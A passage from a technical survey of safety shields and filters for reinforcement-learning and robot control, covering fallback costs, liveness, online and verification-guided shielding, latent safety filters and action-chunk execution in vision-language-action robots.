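Kwon and colleagues add a term that steers the policy away from actions with a high expected cost nearby. They show that this term is zero for any policy that never causes a violation, so it does not change which of those policies is best. Goodall and Belardinelli train the policy inside the learned model without the shield, and end each simulated run at the first unsafe step. The agent therefore experiences the effects of its own proposals without harming a real machine. The final policy was still unsafe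 when they tested it without the shield.

The type of correction affects how much the agent can learn from it. When a backup controller replaces the proposed action, the applied action does not depend on the proposal, so the gradient vanishes in every direction. Projection removes the gradient only in the directions that active constraints block. Masking avoids a mismatch between proposed and applied actions because the agent chooses only among permitted actions, but a continuous action space has no finite list to mask. Kwon and colleagues approximate masking by drawing candidate actions and discarding the unsafe ones.

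Experiments have not established which type of correction works best. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, a method that projects unsafe actions into an acceptable region did poorly on all tasks. However, that method relied on a learned estimate of future cost, while Kwon and colleagues' own shield predicted the next state, so the difference in performance may have nothing to do with projection. Dalal and colleagues compared projection with penalties, and Goodall and Belardinelli compared their shield with two others that also use a backup controller. None of these studies changed the type of correction while keeping everything else the same.

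## What repeated checking and correction costs

In the Hopper test, the shield intervened at every step, so the system ran a learned policy, a learned model and a shield to produce behaviour that the backup controller could have produced alone. A guarantee against violations does not prevent this waste, because it limits neither computing time nor the loss of task performance.

### Four separate costs

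Someone first has to build the shield. At runtime, the shield has to check each action the agent proposes, and when it rejects one, a fallback controller has to supply a replacement. That replacement may serve the task less well than another safe action would have.

The time needed to build a safety layer varies widely. The water tank's shield took less than a second. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, cite a shield that took about six hours to build on a notebook computer, for a game with several moving opponents. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained neural safety filters for a robot arm, and each took three to five days on a powerful graphics processor.

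A designer has to build the shield only once if the environment stays the same. For changing environments, *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) updates the model at runtime and computes a new shield at regular intervals, so the work is repeated. Designers can reduce this work by accepting a weaker result. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) approximates the possible transitions by systematic sampling. A moderate number of samples is enough in practice, but the resulting controllers are only statistically safe, with no strict guarantee. The paper also warns that interventions interfere with the learned policy and can make it less than optimal.

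### A thousand steps with a two-second fallback

Suppose a system runs for T steps and checks every proposal, which takes c_check each time. It calls the fallback controller N times, which takes c_fallback each time. Its total time for trusted computation is

$$C = T \cdot c_{\text{check}} + N \cdot c_{\text{fallback}}$$

Suppose an agent takes T = 1,000 steps, each check takes 1 millisecond, and each call to the fallback controller takes 2 seconds. If the verifier rejects 10 proposals, checking and correction take 1 + 20 = 21 seconds in total. If it rejects all 1,000, they take 1 + 2,000 = 2,001 seconds, or more than half an hour. Neither case has any violations, as long as the fallback controller always has an acceptable action.

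Using the fallback controller alone would take 2,000 seconds, so in the second case the agent makes the system one second slower. To halve the computing time, the agent must cause at most 499 fallback calls. Making the verifier ten times as fast would save only 0.9 seconds in total.

The total also doesn't show how unevenly the time is spread across steps. A step with a rejected proposal takes 2.001 seconds, while any other step takes a millisecond. A controller that schedules a battery once an hour can tolerate that delay, but even one such delay is too long for a robot arm that needs a command every 50 milliseconds.

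The safety theorem from the first section does not guarantee that N is less than T. It covers every agent, including one that always proposes a motor command beyond the machine's limits. With that agent, the verifier rejects all T proposals and the fallback controller supplies T safe actions. This run meets the theorem's conditions with N = T, so those conditions cannot imply a smaller limit. Requiring minimal interference does not lower the limit either, because every rejection was necessary. A smaller limit requires an assumption about how good the agent's proposals are, or a different rule for when to call the fallback controller, such as accepting several checked actions at once.

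### Safe for ever, with no progress

A system can also fail at its task when its fallback requires no computation. Suppose a delivery robot is at a junction and its destination is to the north. The direct route goes down a staircase, but a corridor to the east avoids the stairs and reaches the destination in 12 steps. The agent proposes going north, and the shield rejects this and makes the robot wait.

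The robot is now in the same state as before. If its policy always gives the same action in the same state, it proposes moving north again, and the shield makes it wait again. After 1,000 steps, the robot has broken no rule and has not moved. The fallback takes almost no computing time because "wait" is a fixed command, so the loss is all in task performance.

The robot could escape this loop in several ways. A policy with some randomness would probably try the corridor eventually. An agent that is still learning might stop proposing north if the designer penalises rejected proposals. If the agent ranks its actions, the shield can apply its second choice. But the proof of safety requires none of these, and it also holds for a robot that waits for ever.

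The reason is that the shield enforces only safety properties. "Reach the destination at some point", like "the tank is full at some point", is instead a *liveness property*, a rule that something must eventually happen. Waiting at the junction for ever causes no violation, so the junction belongs to the safe set.

A shield can enforce progress if the task has a deadline. "Reach the destination within 50 steps" is a safety property, because a robot still on its way after step 50 has violated it. Könighofer and colleagues mention such bounded liveness properties among the rules that shields support. The shield would need to count steps. It could let the robot wait 38 times, but with only 12 steps left, the shield would have to block waiting as well as north.

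This solution requires the designer to build the route and its length into the shield, which means solving part of the task that the agent was meant to learn. The counter also multiplies the number of states in the safety game. And if another robot could block the corridor for 50 steps, no strategy could guarantee the deadline, so the starting state would not be in the safe set.

### Table lookups and online computation

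Repeated calls take a lot of computing time mainly when a mechanism solves a new problem at every step. A classical shield only looks up whether a proposed action is allowed, and it can store a replacement in the same table. If each lookup takes a microsecond, 1,000 checks and 1,000 replacements take 2 milliseconds. That computing time hardly matters, but such a shield can still ruin the agent's performance by intervening at every step.

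By contrast, a predictive safety filter computes a plan and the Gaussian process shield runs a simulation at every step, even when they leave the proposed action unchanged. Each check can take a lot of computation, so T · c_check can be large even if N is zero.

A shield built in advance can still be slow to run. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) notes that a shield for a large environment may need a huge database, in which lookups cause significant delays. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements of a shield that made the system 31 to 40 times slower in a simple navigation task called Particle World. That shield took only 2.7 seconds to build, but it had to handle continuous inputs and enforce 1,000 logical formulas.

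Most of that time was spent approving safe actions, because the shield ran at every step but changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, depending on the policy. It prevented all collisions, which occurred at rates of 0.2% to 0.6% without it. The slowdown is relative to a small neural network that decides very quickly, so the ratio alone does not show whether a robot would miss a deadline. If an unshielded step took 0.1 milliseconds, for example, a shielded one would take about 4 milliseconds.

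### Computing only what comes next

*Online shielding* analyses upcoming choices while the agent is running, instead of analysing the whole environment in advance. It relies on many agents not having to make a decision at every step. For example, a service robot in a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the next junction, so the shield uses that time to work out how risky each choice there would be.

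Könighofer and colleagues implemented this for a two-player version of *Snake*, in which each player steers a growing line through a maze and must avoid hitting the other. When the agent's snake enters a corridor, the shield builds a small MDP of what could happen in the next h steps, including every move the opponent might make. It calculates the lowest achievable collision risk for each next corridor, then applies the δ-shield's rule. If the opponent commits to a corridor in the meantime, the shield can update its results, reusing most of the earlier calculation.

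They timed 200 of these computations for each setting. When the shield looked up to 17 steps ahead, every computation took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. The time grew exponentially with the number of steps. Close to 30 steps, the average exceeded 10 seconds and the worst cases took minutes. The length of the snakes made little difference, although the number of possible positions grows exponentially with it.

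The offline shield that took six hours to compute looked only 10 steps ahead, in a similar game on a map of comparable size. At one second per decision, an online shield would use six hours of computing time after 21,600 decisions. Online shielding is therefore useful when the agent will visit only a small part of a large environment, or when the environment changes. In a small environment that the agent visits millions of times, a precomputed table may take less computing time.

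Online shielding also does not reduce the number of checks. It does the computation while the agent is travelling between decisions, and some of that computation covers situations that never arise. An agent that has to decide at every step, like the car on the cliff road, has almost no such time. Könighofer and colleagues give no upper limit on how long a computation can take, so the agent must be able to wait safely if the result is late. The shield also does not account for anything beyond its horizon, which can leave the agent in a position where every action is risky.

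With a simpler learning method, the shielded agent never lost a game through a collision during training. It later won 96 of 100 games, while an agent trained without a shield won 54. But with deep Q-learning, most policies trained with a shield were less safe once it was removed than policies trained without one. Penalizing blocked actions did not solve this. Because the shield has to stay on, T in the cost formula includes every step the agent takes for as long as it is in use.

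### Leaving the shield off where the policy is verified

Corsi and colleagues look for situations in which a fully trained policy needs no shield. They trained more than 250 agents for each of two tasks and chose the five best for each. On Particle World, none of the five had a collision in 100 random trials. But a formal verifier, which can prove statements about all the inputs in a region, found that each policy would act unsafely on some inputs, so testing alone did not justify switching the shield off.

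*Verification-guided shielding* first divides all possible inputs into regions and uses random samples to estimate which ones are safe. A formal verifier then checks the regions that look safe and reclassifies any in which it finds a counterexample. This can leave many unsafe regions, about 60,000 on average in Particle World. Searching through them at every step would take too long, so the method merges neighbouring regions. A merged region may include some safe inputs, so the shield may run more often than necessary, but the merged regions still cover every unsafe input.

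At runtime, the system tests whether the current input lies in an unsafe region and calls the shield only if it does. The table gives the ranges over five policies for each task. *Slowdown* compares the same policy's computing time with and without a shield.

| Task | Slowdown, shield always on | Steps with the shield on, guided | Slowdown, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31 to 40 times | 29% to 45% | 13 to 22 times |
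| Mapless Navigation | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1% to 62% | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

The savings in Particle World are substantial, but the system is still at least 13 times slower than without a shield. Running time falls slightly less than in proportion to the number of shield calls. For one policy, the shield was on for 28.6% of the steps, which should have cut a 40-fold slowdown to about 12-fold, but the measured slowdown was 14-fold. The region test itself takes some time, and Corsi and colleagues note that the result also depends on the number of steps in an episode.

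In exchange, the designer has more work to do beforehand. Formal verification took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per policy on a computing cluster, and the other steps took minutes. The results apply to one trained network, so a policy that continues to learn would have to be verified again. For Mapless Navigation, in which a robot finds its way with local sensors only, Corsi and colleagues saved time by skipping formal verification and relying on the random samples, so the regions without a shield are safe only with high probability.

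### Putting a price on interventions

These two methods make the shield cheaper to run, but they do not weigh the effect of an intervention on the task. *Quantitative shields*, which researchers introduced in 2019, include this effect in the game from which they build the shield. One score measures how badly the system performs, such as the length of the queues at a road junction. A second score charges the shield for each command it changes. The shield minimises

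$$\lambda \cdot \text{interference} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \text{poor performance}$$

where both scores are long-run averages and λ lies between 0 and 1. In each round of the game, the controller chooses a command, the shield keeps or changes it, and chance determines what happens next. The construction treats the controller as an opponent that tries to make the total as large as possible.

If each change carries a penalty of 1, an intervention is worthwhile only if it improves the performance score by more than λ/(1 − λ) over time. This threshold is about 0.67 when λ = 0.4 and 4 when λ = 0.8, so at the higher setting the shield intervenes only when doing so would improve the score substantially.

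The solution of the game is a table, and in simulations of traffic lights run by a neural network, the table for one junction had 2,592 entries and took minutes to compute. For most values of λ, the shield changed well under 10% of the commands. When the penalty for intervening was too low, traffic got worse because the simple shield overrode too many decisions of a controller that used more information. When the penalty was too high, the shield never intervened. At λ = 0.4, the shield reduced waiting times even in the kind of traffic the controller had been trained on.

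Such a shield can also get a stalled system moving again. In one simulation, a badly trained controller worked well at first and then left the main road on red indefinitely, which brought traffic in the whole city to a halt. The shield restarted traffic by changing a total of 20 commands. Leaving the road on red did not break the rule against two green lights, so a shield that enforced only that rule would not have intervened.

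However, if the designer only assigns accidents a large penalty instead of forbidding them, the shield may accept a small chance of one to avoid many interventions. The shield is also optimal only for the simplified traffic model. If cars arrive in a different pattern from the one in the model, there is no guarantee about waiting times on the real roads.

### Latent safety filters in 2026

Robots that work from camera images pose a harder problem, because nobody can write down a table or a simple formula that covers every possible image. A neural network can compress the images into a list of numbers, called a *latent*, and a *latent safety filter* uses this list to check whether an action is safe. Tabbara and colleagues trained such filters to follow instructions like "avoid the wine bottle". A network called the critic estimates how close the robot will come to breaking the rule if it takes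 the proposed action and then acts as safely as it can. If the critic estimates that the robot will come too close, the filter replaces the action.

The researchers tested the filters on a simulated robot arm controlled by a simple program that ignored the obstacles. In Safe Grab, the arm had to move a block to a goal. In Safe Wipe, it had to clean a patch of dirt, and success is the share of dirt removed. Some filters received the exact positions of all objects, and others received camera images. For each type of input, the researchers compared one general filter with separate filters for each obstacle. The numbers are percentages over 50 scenes, and *changed* is the average share of steps at which the filter replaced the action.

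| Filter | Safe Grab: success | Collisions | Changed | Safe Wipe: success | Collisions | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 76 | – | 62 | 84 | – |
| Positions, separate | 62 | 48 | 17.7 | 14.9 | 18 | 20.4 |
| Positions, general | 60 | 46 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 48 | 19.4 |
| Images, separate | 54 | 56 | 18.6 | 6.4 | 58 | 17.9 |
| Images, general | 40 | 46 | 18.4 | 6.4 | 72 | 12.5 |

All the filters reduced collisions, but none came close to eliminating them, and Tabbara and colleagues claim no guarantee. The intervention rate does not reliably predict the effect on the task. With exact positions, the general filter changed half as many actions in Safe Grab as the separate filters did, with almost the same success and collision rates. And changing fewer than one action in ten lowered the success rate from 100% to 60%.

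This drop exaggerates the loss, because Safe Grab counts an episode as a success even if the arm hit an obstacle. Without a filter, 24% of episodes succeeded without a collision. With the general filter and exact positions, the figure could be from 14% to 54%, depending on how many of the successful episodes included a collision. The published rates are therefore not enough to determine whether this filter made safe success more or less common.

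The results for Safe Wipe are clearer. Even if every collision had happened in an episode with no cleaning, the filtered robots would still have removed at most 15% of the dirt. Recordings show the arm jittering in front of an obstacle without advancing, much like the robot at the junction. The program keeps proposing the same path, and the filter keeps rejecting it. In a third task, stacking blocks in a given order, interventions were essential because the program always reached for the wrong block first. The filters raised the success rate for three blocks from zero to between 28% and 52%. With four blocks, however, the filters that used images changed about 70% of the actions, and the robots using them completed at most 2% of the stacks.

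Computing time is a further obstacle. The arm needs a command every 50 milliseconds, and the filter takes about 42 milliseconds to turn the images into a latent and less than half a millisecond to run the critic. It has to do both even when it approves the action. The program that controls the arm needs less than half a millisecond to choose an action.

If the filter rejects the action, it can apply the output of a second network trained only for safety, which brings the total to about 43 milliseconds. In the main tests, it instead generated up to 200 candidates and applied the acceptable one closest to the proposal. This took about 220 milliseconds, more than four times the limit. The results in the table do not reflect this delay, because the simulator paused while the filter ran. A real arm would have to use the faster method or fewer candidates. With three blocks and camera images, the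 success rate was 52% with the slower method and 33% with the faster one. The gap was smaller in other settings, and in two of them the faster method did better.

A filter can also waste calls by rejecting safe actions. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) trace part of this problem to the latent representation. If a safe situation and an unsafe one have the same representation, the filter must treat them alike, and a cautious filter rejects the proposed action in both. Training the filter better cannot help, because the representation has lost the information needed to tell them apart.

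To measure how often safe and unsafe actions are hard to tell apart, recorded actions are sorted into cells with similar latents and similar actions. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If a log contains 950 safe and 50 unsafe actions, and 190 of the safe ones share a cell with an unsafe one, the overlap is 190/950, or 20%. A filter that makes one decision per cell can reject all 50 unsafe actions only by rejecting those 190 safe ones too. With a 1-millisecond check for each action and a 2-second fallback for each rejection, the 1,000 actions would take 1 + 240 × 2 = 481 seconds, including 380 seconds spent replacing safe actions.

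The overlap is a strict minimum only for filters that decide cell by cell and only on the recorded data. In practice, Mootz and colleagues use a finer filter that gives each action a danger score and rejects actions that score above a threshold. They set the threshold by conformal prediction from the scores of known unsafe actions. With 99 such scores and an allowed error rate of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score, and a new unsafe action from the same distribution has at most a 5% probability of passing the filter.

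This bound holds for any latent and any score, even poor ones. But a poor latent or score typically makes the filter reject more safe actions, so two filters with the same safety guarantee can differ greatly in how often they call the fallback controller. In a simulated navigation task, Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using safety labels: training a classifier on an existing latent, including the labels when training the latent, and training a separate network only for safety. At the same allowed error rate, the separate network had the lowest overlap, rejected the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

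## Why a safe action does not license a sequence

A shield's approval covers one action from one observed state. Whether the next action is safe is unknown until the system observes the next state, so the system has to observe, propose and check at every step. Approving several actions together would save much of this work, because the system could execute them without a new decision in between.

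### What makes a prefix safe

As before, T(s,a) is the set of states that can follow action a in state s, and W is the safe set. If a system in state s commits to the actions a₁, …, a_k, the states it could be in after i actions are

$$R_0 = \{s\}, \qquad R_i = \bigcup_{s' \in R_{i-1}} T(s', a_i)$$

The prefix is *safe* if none of the sets R₁, …, R_k contains a bad state and R_k lies entirely inside W. The system then violates no constraint during the prefix, under any disturbance the model allows, and from every state it could end in, some strategy can still avoid violations forever.

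Requiring the end state to be in W rules out prefixes like the car's two coasting steps on the cliff road, which break no rule but leave the car unable to stop. The intermediate states need no separate condition. From each of them, the rest of the prefix leads into W without a violation, so they are in W too.

For k = 1, the definition is the same as the shield's rule that T(s,a) must lie inside W. For longer prefixes, the two differ because a shield receives a new observation after each step and can permit different actions in different states. The actions in a committed prefix are all chosen in advance, so the same list has to work in every state the system might have reached. Control engineers call the shield's method feedback, or closed-loop control, and the fixed list open-loop control.

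### The tank at 90 litres

In the simplified water tank, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres per second while the valve is open, falls by 0 or 1 while it is closed, and must stay between 1 and 99. Suppose the level is 90 and the valve is closed but free to open. If the valve opens, the level is at most 98 after four seconds, and by then the valve has been open long enough to close again, so the system can still prevent an overflow. After five seconds, the level could be 100. The system can therefore commit to keeping the valve open for four seconds but not for five.

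A shield that gets a reading every second still allows a fifth second if the reading after four is 97 or lower, because one more second then brings the level to 99 at most. If rises of 0, 1 and 2 litres were equally likely and independent, the reading would be 98 in only one run out of 81. The shield would close the valve in that run and leave it open in the other 80, whereas a commitment made at the start has to exclude the fifth second in all 81.

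Over longer periods, feedback can keep a system safe when no fixed plan can. From 50 litres, a shield can keep the tank within its limits indefinitely, but a valve timetable written in advance must be safe however the water level changes. Every open second could add 2 litres while every closed second removes nothing, so the timetable can contain at most 24 open seconds. Every open second could also add nothing while every closed second removes 1 litre, which limits it to 49 closed seconds. No timetable longer than 73 seconds is therefore safe, whatever the order of open and closed seconds.

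Commitment is more conservative than a shield because uncertainty accumulates between observations. After four seconds without a reading, the possible levels span 8 litres, whereas a shield with a fresh reading has to allow for a span of only 2. If the level rose by exactly 1 litre per second, no uncertainty would accumulate, and both would allow nine seconds. If it rose by between 0.9 and 1.1 litres per second, a commitment could last eight seconds and the shield would allow eight or nine. With the original range of 0 to 2 litres per second, a commitment can last four seconds, while the shield allows at least four, with no upper limit, since the level may never rise.

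The gap closes only if the dynamics are both deterministic and known. If the rise is constant but nobody has measured it, a committed sequence of actions still has to allow for 2 litres per second.

### Commitments that shields already handle

Shields can deal with commitments. The tank's three-second valve rule is one, and the designer writes it into the specification. Before training begins, the construction tests every level for a safe prefix of length three, and this test produces the 93-litre limit on opening the valve. The shield is just as cautious when the level is low. Alshiekh and colleagues show a state in which it forbids closing the valve because the tank might then run dry, although the level could also stay the same.

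The valve rule covers one setting held for a fixed time. To cover other sequences, a designer could treat every sequence of k actions as a single move in the safety game. Two valve settings over five seconds give 32 moves, but ten actions over eight steps give 100 million. It is then more practical to compute the sets R₁, …, R_k only for the sequence the agent proposes, which requires the model and the safe set at runtime.

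Shields for delayed observations also have to reason several steps ahead. Suppose each reading of the tank arrives d seconds late and the valve has been open in the meantime. The present level may be up to 2d litres above the reading, so the shield can allow another open second only if

$$\text{reading} + 2(d+1) \le 99$$

Without a delay, the highest reading that permits another open second is 97. With a two-second delay it is 93, and with a four-second delay it is 89. A four-second-old reading of 90 therefore doesn't permit another open second, for the same reason that a five-second commitment from 90 is unsafe. The shield must also store the actions applied since the reading, because the possible levels depend on them. It still receives a reading and makes a decision every second, so it can handle late readings, but it doesn't let the agent commit to actions in advance or reduce the number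 of calls.

A predictive safety filter comes closer, since it computes a sequence of actions at every step and keeps all but the first as a backup. With an exact model, this backup is a safe prefix, and the car could execute it without taking new measurements. When the model has errors, the tighter limits that Wabersich and Zeilinger set for later steps are not enough to make this safe, because they rely on feedback to correct some of the deviation. The backup is also of little use for the task, because it only brings the system to the terminal set, which for the car means braking to a halt.

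None of these mechanisms takes task cost into account. The valve rule permits opening at 40 litres and at 90, even if one wastes far more energy than the other. A poor choice also does more damage when the system commits to it, because nothing corrects it until the prefix ends. In the battery experiments by Zhou and colleagues, for example, committing to every verified prefix was safe but had a high task cost.

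### Deciding when to measure and recompute

Control engineers have developed two ways to avoid recomputing the control action at every step. In *event-triggered control*, the system keeps measuring but calls the controller only when the measurements differ too much from the controller's predictions. In *self-triggered control*, the controller calculates in advance how long its action can stay in effect, and the system takes no measurements until that time is up.

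In self-triggered control of the tank, the controller waits for the length of the longest safe prefix before it takes another reading. If the valve is already open and the reading is L litres, the valve can stay open for another (99 − L)/2 seconds, rounded down. Suppose the reading is 50 and the level in fact rises by 1 litre per second. The controller waits 24 seconds and reads 74, then waits 12 seconds and reads 86. The next waits last 6, 3, 2 and 1 seconds. At 98 litres the permitted time is zero and the valve closes, 48 seconds after the start. Each wait is cautious, but the next reading lets the controller recover the lost time, so the valve closes at the same moment as it would under a shield that reads the level every second, after 7 readings instead of 49.

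Event-triggered control can run longer plans because it keeps taking readings. Suppose the controller starts at 90 litres, predicts a rise of 1 litre per second, and must recompute if a reading is more than 3 litres above the prediction. In the second after an acceptable reading, the level can rise at most 1 litre further above the prediction, so it is never more than 4 litres above it. The predicted level must therefore stay at or below 95 litres, which allows a five-second plan, while a committed prefix could last only four seconds. Whether the controller carries out the fifth second of the plan depends on the readings, as it does with a shield.

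Which method saves more time depends on whether measuring or computing is slower. If a reading takes almost no time and the controller has to solve a large optimisation problem, event-triggering avoids most of the computation. It helps much less if the measurement is the slow part, as in the latent safety filter of Tabbara and colleagues. Both methods are safe only if somebody can bound the disturbances. If a burst pipe adds 5 litres in a second, the tank can overflow under either method.

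### Robots that execute actions in chunks

Many robot policies choose several actions at a time. Vision-language-action models are large and slow, so they usually predict a short sequence of actions, called an *action chunk*, from one set of camera images. The robot executes all or part of the chunk before the model runs again.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ChunkVLA-AM*, adapted such a model to a robot arm meant to retrieve parts from 3D printers. The model predicts eight actions from each image, and the arm carries them out open loop before the camera takes another image. Software checks that each action keeps the arm inside its workspace and above the build plate, moves it at most 5 millimetres along any axis and turns it by at most 0.05 radians. If an action fails the check, the software discards the rest of the chunk.

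The arm moved a red or blue block from one point to another in 39 of 42 trials. In the other three, it released the block at the wrong height and the block toppled. The checks could not have prevented this, because they apply only to the arm's own movement. They limit the arm to 40 millimetres along each axis between images, but they would allow a movement towards a hand that had entered the workspace since the last image. Liu and colleagues warn against treating their limits on action size as safety guarantees.

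Executing more actions before predicting again saves computation but delays the robot's response to errors. *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on a real arm with four tasks, including flipping a mug and stacking cubes. The model predicted 20 actions at a time, and the arm ran at 30 actions per second. The last row of the table is for A³, the paper's method for automatically choosing how many actions to execute.

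| Actions executed per chunk | Success (%) | Model calls per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.5 | 91.5 |
| 10 | 67.9 | 32.7 |
| 15 | 79.2 | 17.7 |
| 20 | 73.3 | 12.4 |
| Adaptive (13.5 on average) | 84.6 | 17.2 |

The shortest length gave by far the worst results, although it provided the most feedback. In a safety game, extra observations cannot hurt, because a strategy can ignore them. But a learned policy produces a new plan at every call, and successive plans may not fit together. *Commit While Futures Agree* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also notes that frequent replanning can make the motion less consistent. The best length for the task can therefore be longer or shorter than the longest safe prefix. Fifteen actions worked well here, but nobody had shown that it was safe to move for that half second without new observations.

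### Correcting a whole chunk

A safety layer can correct a chunk of actions before the robot executes it. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a layer, along with a benchmark of 75 tasks that test the safety of robot models. Even models trained on collision-free demonstrations still had collisions. In a simulated test with unfamiliar objects held in a human hand, the model with the best overall results completed 51.3% of episodes and collided in 10.0%. A conventional motion planner with privileged information about the scene completed 87.0% without a collision.

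A filter that corrects each action separately can make the arm jitter, because every correction responds only to the immediate surroundings. Cui and colleagues correct all H actions in the chunk together by solving

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u,\,\xi}\;& \sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\|u_k-u_k^{\text{nom}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{H-1}\|u_k-u_{k-1}\|^2 + \rho\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\xi_k \\
\text{subject to }\;& z_{k+1}=f(z_k,u_k), \\
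& h(z_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(z_k)-\xi_k, \quad \xi_k \ge 0
\end{aligned}
$$

The first sum keeps the applied actions u close to the proposed actions u^nom, and the second keeps consecutive actions similar so that the motion is smooth. The function h is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a required margin. As in the discrete barrier condition described earlier, h may shrink by at most a fraction γ per step. With γ = 0.2, an arm that starts 10 centimetres outside the margin must still be at least 1.7 centimetres outside it after eight steps.

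The *slack variables* ξ weaken this condition. They ensure that the problem has a solution even when the arm cannot keep its distance, but they also let the filter break the constraint in exchange for a penalty. In a one-step example that ignores smoothness, the arm is 1 centimetre outside the margin, and the proposed action would carry it 1 centimetre inside. With γ = 0.2, the constraint requires h to be at least 0.8, so the action needs a correction of 1.8 centimetres. The filter picks the correction x that minimises x² + ρ(1.8 − x), which is x = ρ/2 as long as ρ is below 3.6. With ρ = 1, it corrects by half a centimetre, and the arm still ends up inside the margin.

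The filter also tests only one predicted path. A safe prefix must satisfy the constraints in every state the model allows, but here the function f gives a single next state, with no disturbance. For a moving obstacle, checking the constraint requires the obstacle's position at each future step, and a person's hand may not move as predicted. A positive distance also doesn't prove that the arm can stop in time, although this matters less for an arm that moves in small, slow steps than for a fast car.

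Cui and colleagues demonstrate the filter on a real robot arm that has to move a bowl onto a plate with a fragile bottle in the way. The arm knocked the bottle over without the filter, but went around it and completed the task when the filter was on. This shows that the filter can work, but it is a single example, and the paper gives no collision or success rates for it.

### Choosing how much of a chunk to execute

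Other methods leave the proposed actions unchanged and choose how many of them to execute. They resemble self-triggered control, since the robot decides before moving when to take its next image. However, they have no bound on disturbances and instead use signs that the prediction is reliable.

A³ checks whether the model's outputs are consistent. It samples eight chunks, computes the path each would produce, groups similar paths and uses the most typical path in the best group as a draft. It compares paths because small differences between actions add up to large differences in position. The model then generates each action in the draft twice more, once with all the earlier actions held fixed and once with the actions on which the samples agreed more held fixed. If either result differs from the draft by more than a threshold, execution stops before that action. For example, if the first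 six actions pass and the seventh fails, the robot executes only the first six, even if the eighth would pass.

Li and colleagues argue that comparing actions can mislead, because different movements may lead to the same result, while nearly identical movements near an object may not. Their method, CA³C, therefore compares predicted consequences. It samples three chunks and uses a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change, to produce a future for each. All three predictions use the same random noise, so they differ mainly because of the actions. At each future step k, the method calculates

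$$U_k = \frac{D_k}{M_k}$$

where M_k is the average squared change from the present scene and D_k is the average squared distance of the three futures from their mean. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If U_k is 0.1, a tenth of the predicted change depends on which chunk the robot executes. The method then fits both a straight line and a line with an upward bend to the values of U. If the bend describes them sufficiently better, the robot executes the actions up to the bend. Otherwise, it executes as many as the method permits.

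*ChunkTrust* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to choose how much of a chunk to execute without sampling several chunks. The method measures how much the chunk's rapid variations change during generation and how smoothly the chunk continues the robot's recent motion. It scores a few candidate lengths on both measures, adjusts each score by how well that length scored earlier in the episode, and executes the chunk up to a weighted average of the lengths.

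All three methods improved overall success in their main tests, but executing a fixed number of actions at a time often came close. CA³C raised one model's success rate on 24 simulated tasks from 88.1% to 93.5%. The original model always executed five actions at a time, and executing eight or ten instead gave 92.9% in a smaller test. On two real-robot tasks, CA³C succeeded in 72 of 100 trials, compared with 67 for the original policy.

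On the real arm, A³ had a success rate of 84.6%, against 79.2% for the best fixed length. This advantage came entirely from hanging a mug on a hook, where A³ succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts, against 7 of 20 with a fixed length of 15. It did no better on two of the other tasks and slightly worse on stacking cubes. ChunkTrust had a larger test, in which success over 50 simulated tasks rose from 56.7% to 63.5%. An adaptive length is still convenient, because nobody has to find the best fixed length for each task.

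Adaptive execution can also increase computation. On four tasks, ChunkTrust made roughly twice as many model calls as executing all 50 actions of every chunk, and success rose from 22% to between 32.5% and 34.9%, depending on the number of candidate lengths.

### Agreement between predictions is not a safety bound

These results are evidence of reliability under each test's conditions. The tests count completed tasks or partial progress, not violations, so a robot that knocks something over on the way to its goal may still count as successful. Success rates are also weak evidence about rare accidents. To show with 95% confidence that accidents happen in fewer than one in 1,000 trials, a researcher needs about 3,000 trials without an accident.

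Warning signals can be low even when the robot is about to fail. Huang and colleagues examined 1,600 simulated episodes in which a robot always executed 50 actions. When both of their warning signals were high, 97.4% of episodes failed, but 50.2% still failed when both were low. The signals are useful for comparing situations, but a low reading does not mean a prefix is safe.

When Chen and colleagues hid 55% of the image pixels, A³ raised success from 66.6% to 72.6%. More than a quarter of the episodes still failed, yet A³ executed an average of 7.5 of the ten predicted actions. They acknowledge that A³ cannot detect a wrong prediction that the model makes consistently. On the real arm, the gripper sometimes hid the rim of the mug from the camera, and checking the model against itself could not supply the missing information.

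Another limitation of CA³C is that it selects the length by looking for a bend in the disagreement rather than a high level. If U rises steadily from 5% to 50% over ten steps, a straight line fits perfectly and the robot executes all ten actions. The method also never selects fewer than four actions, even if the predicted futures differ from the start, whereas a safety test must be able to reject the first action. Li and colleagues say that disagreement is not a calibrated estimate of the model's error, and that an inaccurate world model can produce false agreement.

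Monitoring the robot during execution would catch some of these errors. Huang and colleagues mention VLA-Corrector, which checks whether execution drifts from a learned prediction, and another method that runs the model again when the scene changes. Both are forms of event-triggered control. They can react to a hand that enters the workspace, but they guarantee safety only if the robot can still avoid the hand when they detect it.

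A designer could combine a reliability signal with a test for safe prefixes by executing the shorter of the two lengths they give. If the tank held 90 litres, and the signal gave eight seconds with the valve open but the test allowed only four, the valve would stay open for four. The guarantee would then hold however poor the signal was. For the tank, the test needs only the limits on inflow and outflow. For an arm working near people, it needs limits on how the people and every nearby object can move before the next image, and none of these chunk-based methods provides those limits.

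## Accepting a checked prefix within a cost budget

A safe prefix can still do the task badly. Zhou and colleagues' method, Certificate-Gated Prefix Acceptance (CGPA), therefore commits to a proposed prefix only if it is safe and isn't expected to cost much more than leaving the task to the fallback controller.

### An idea from text generation

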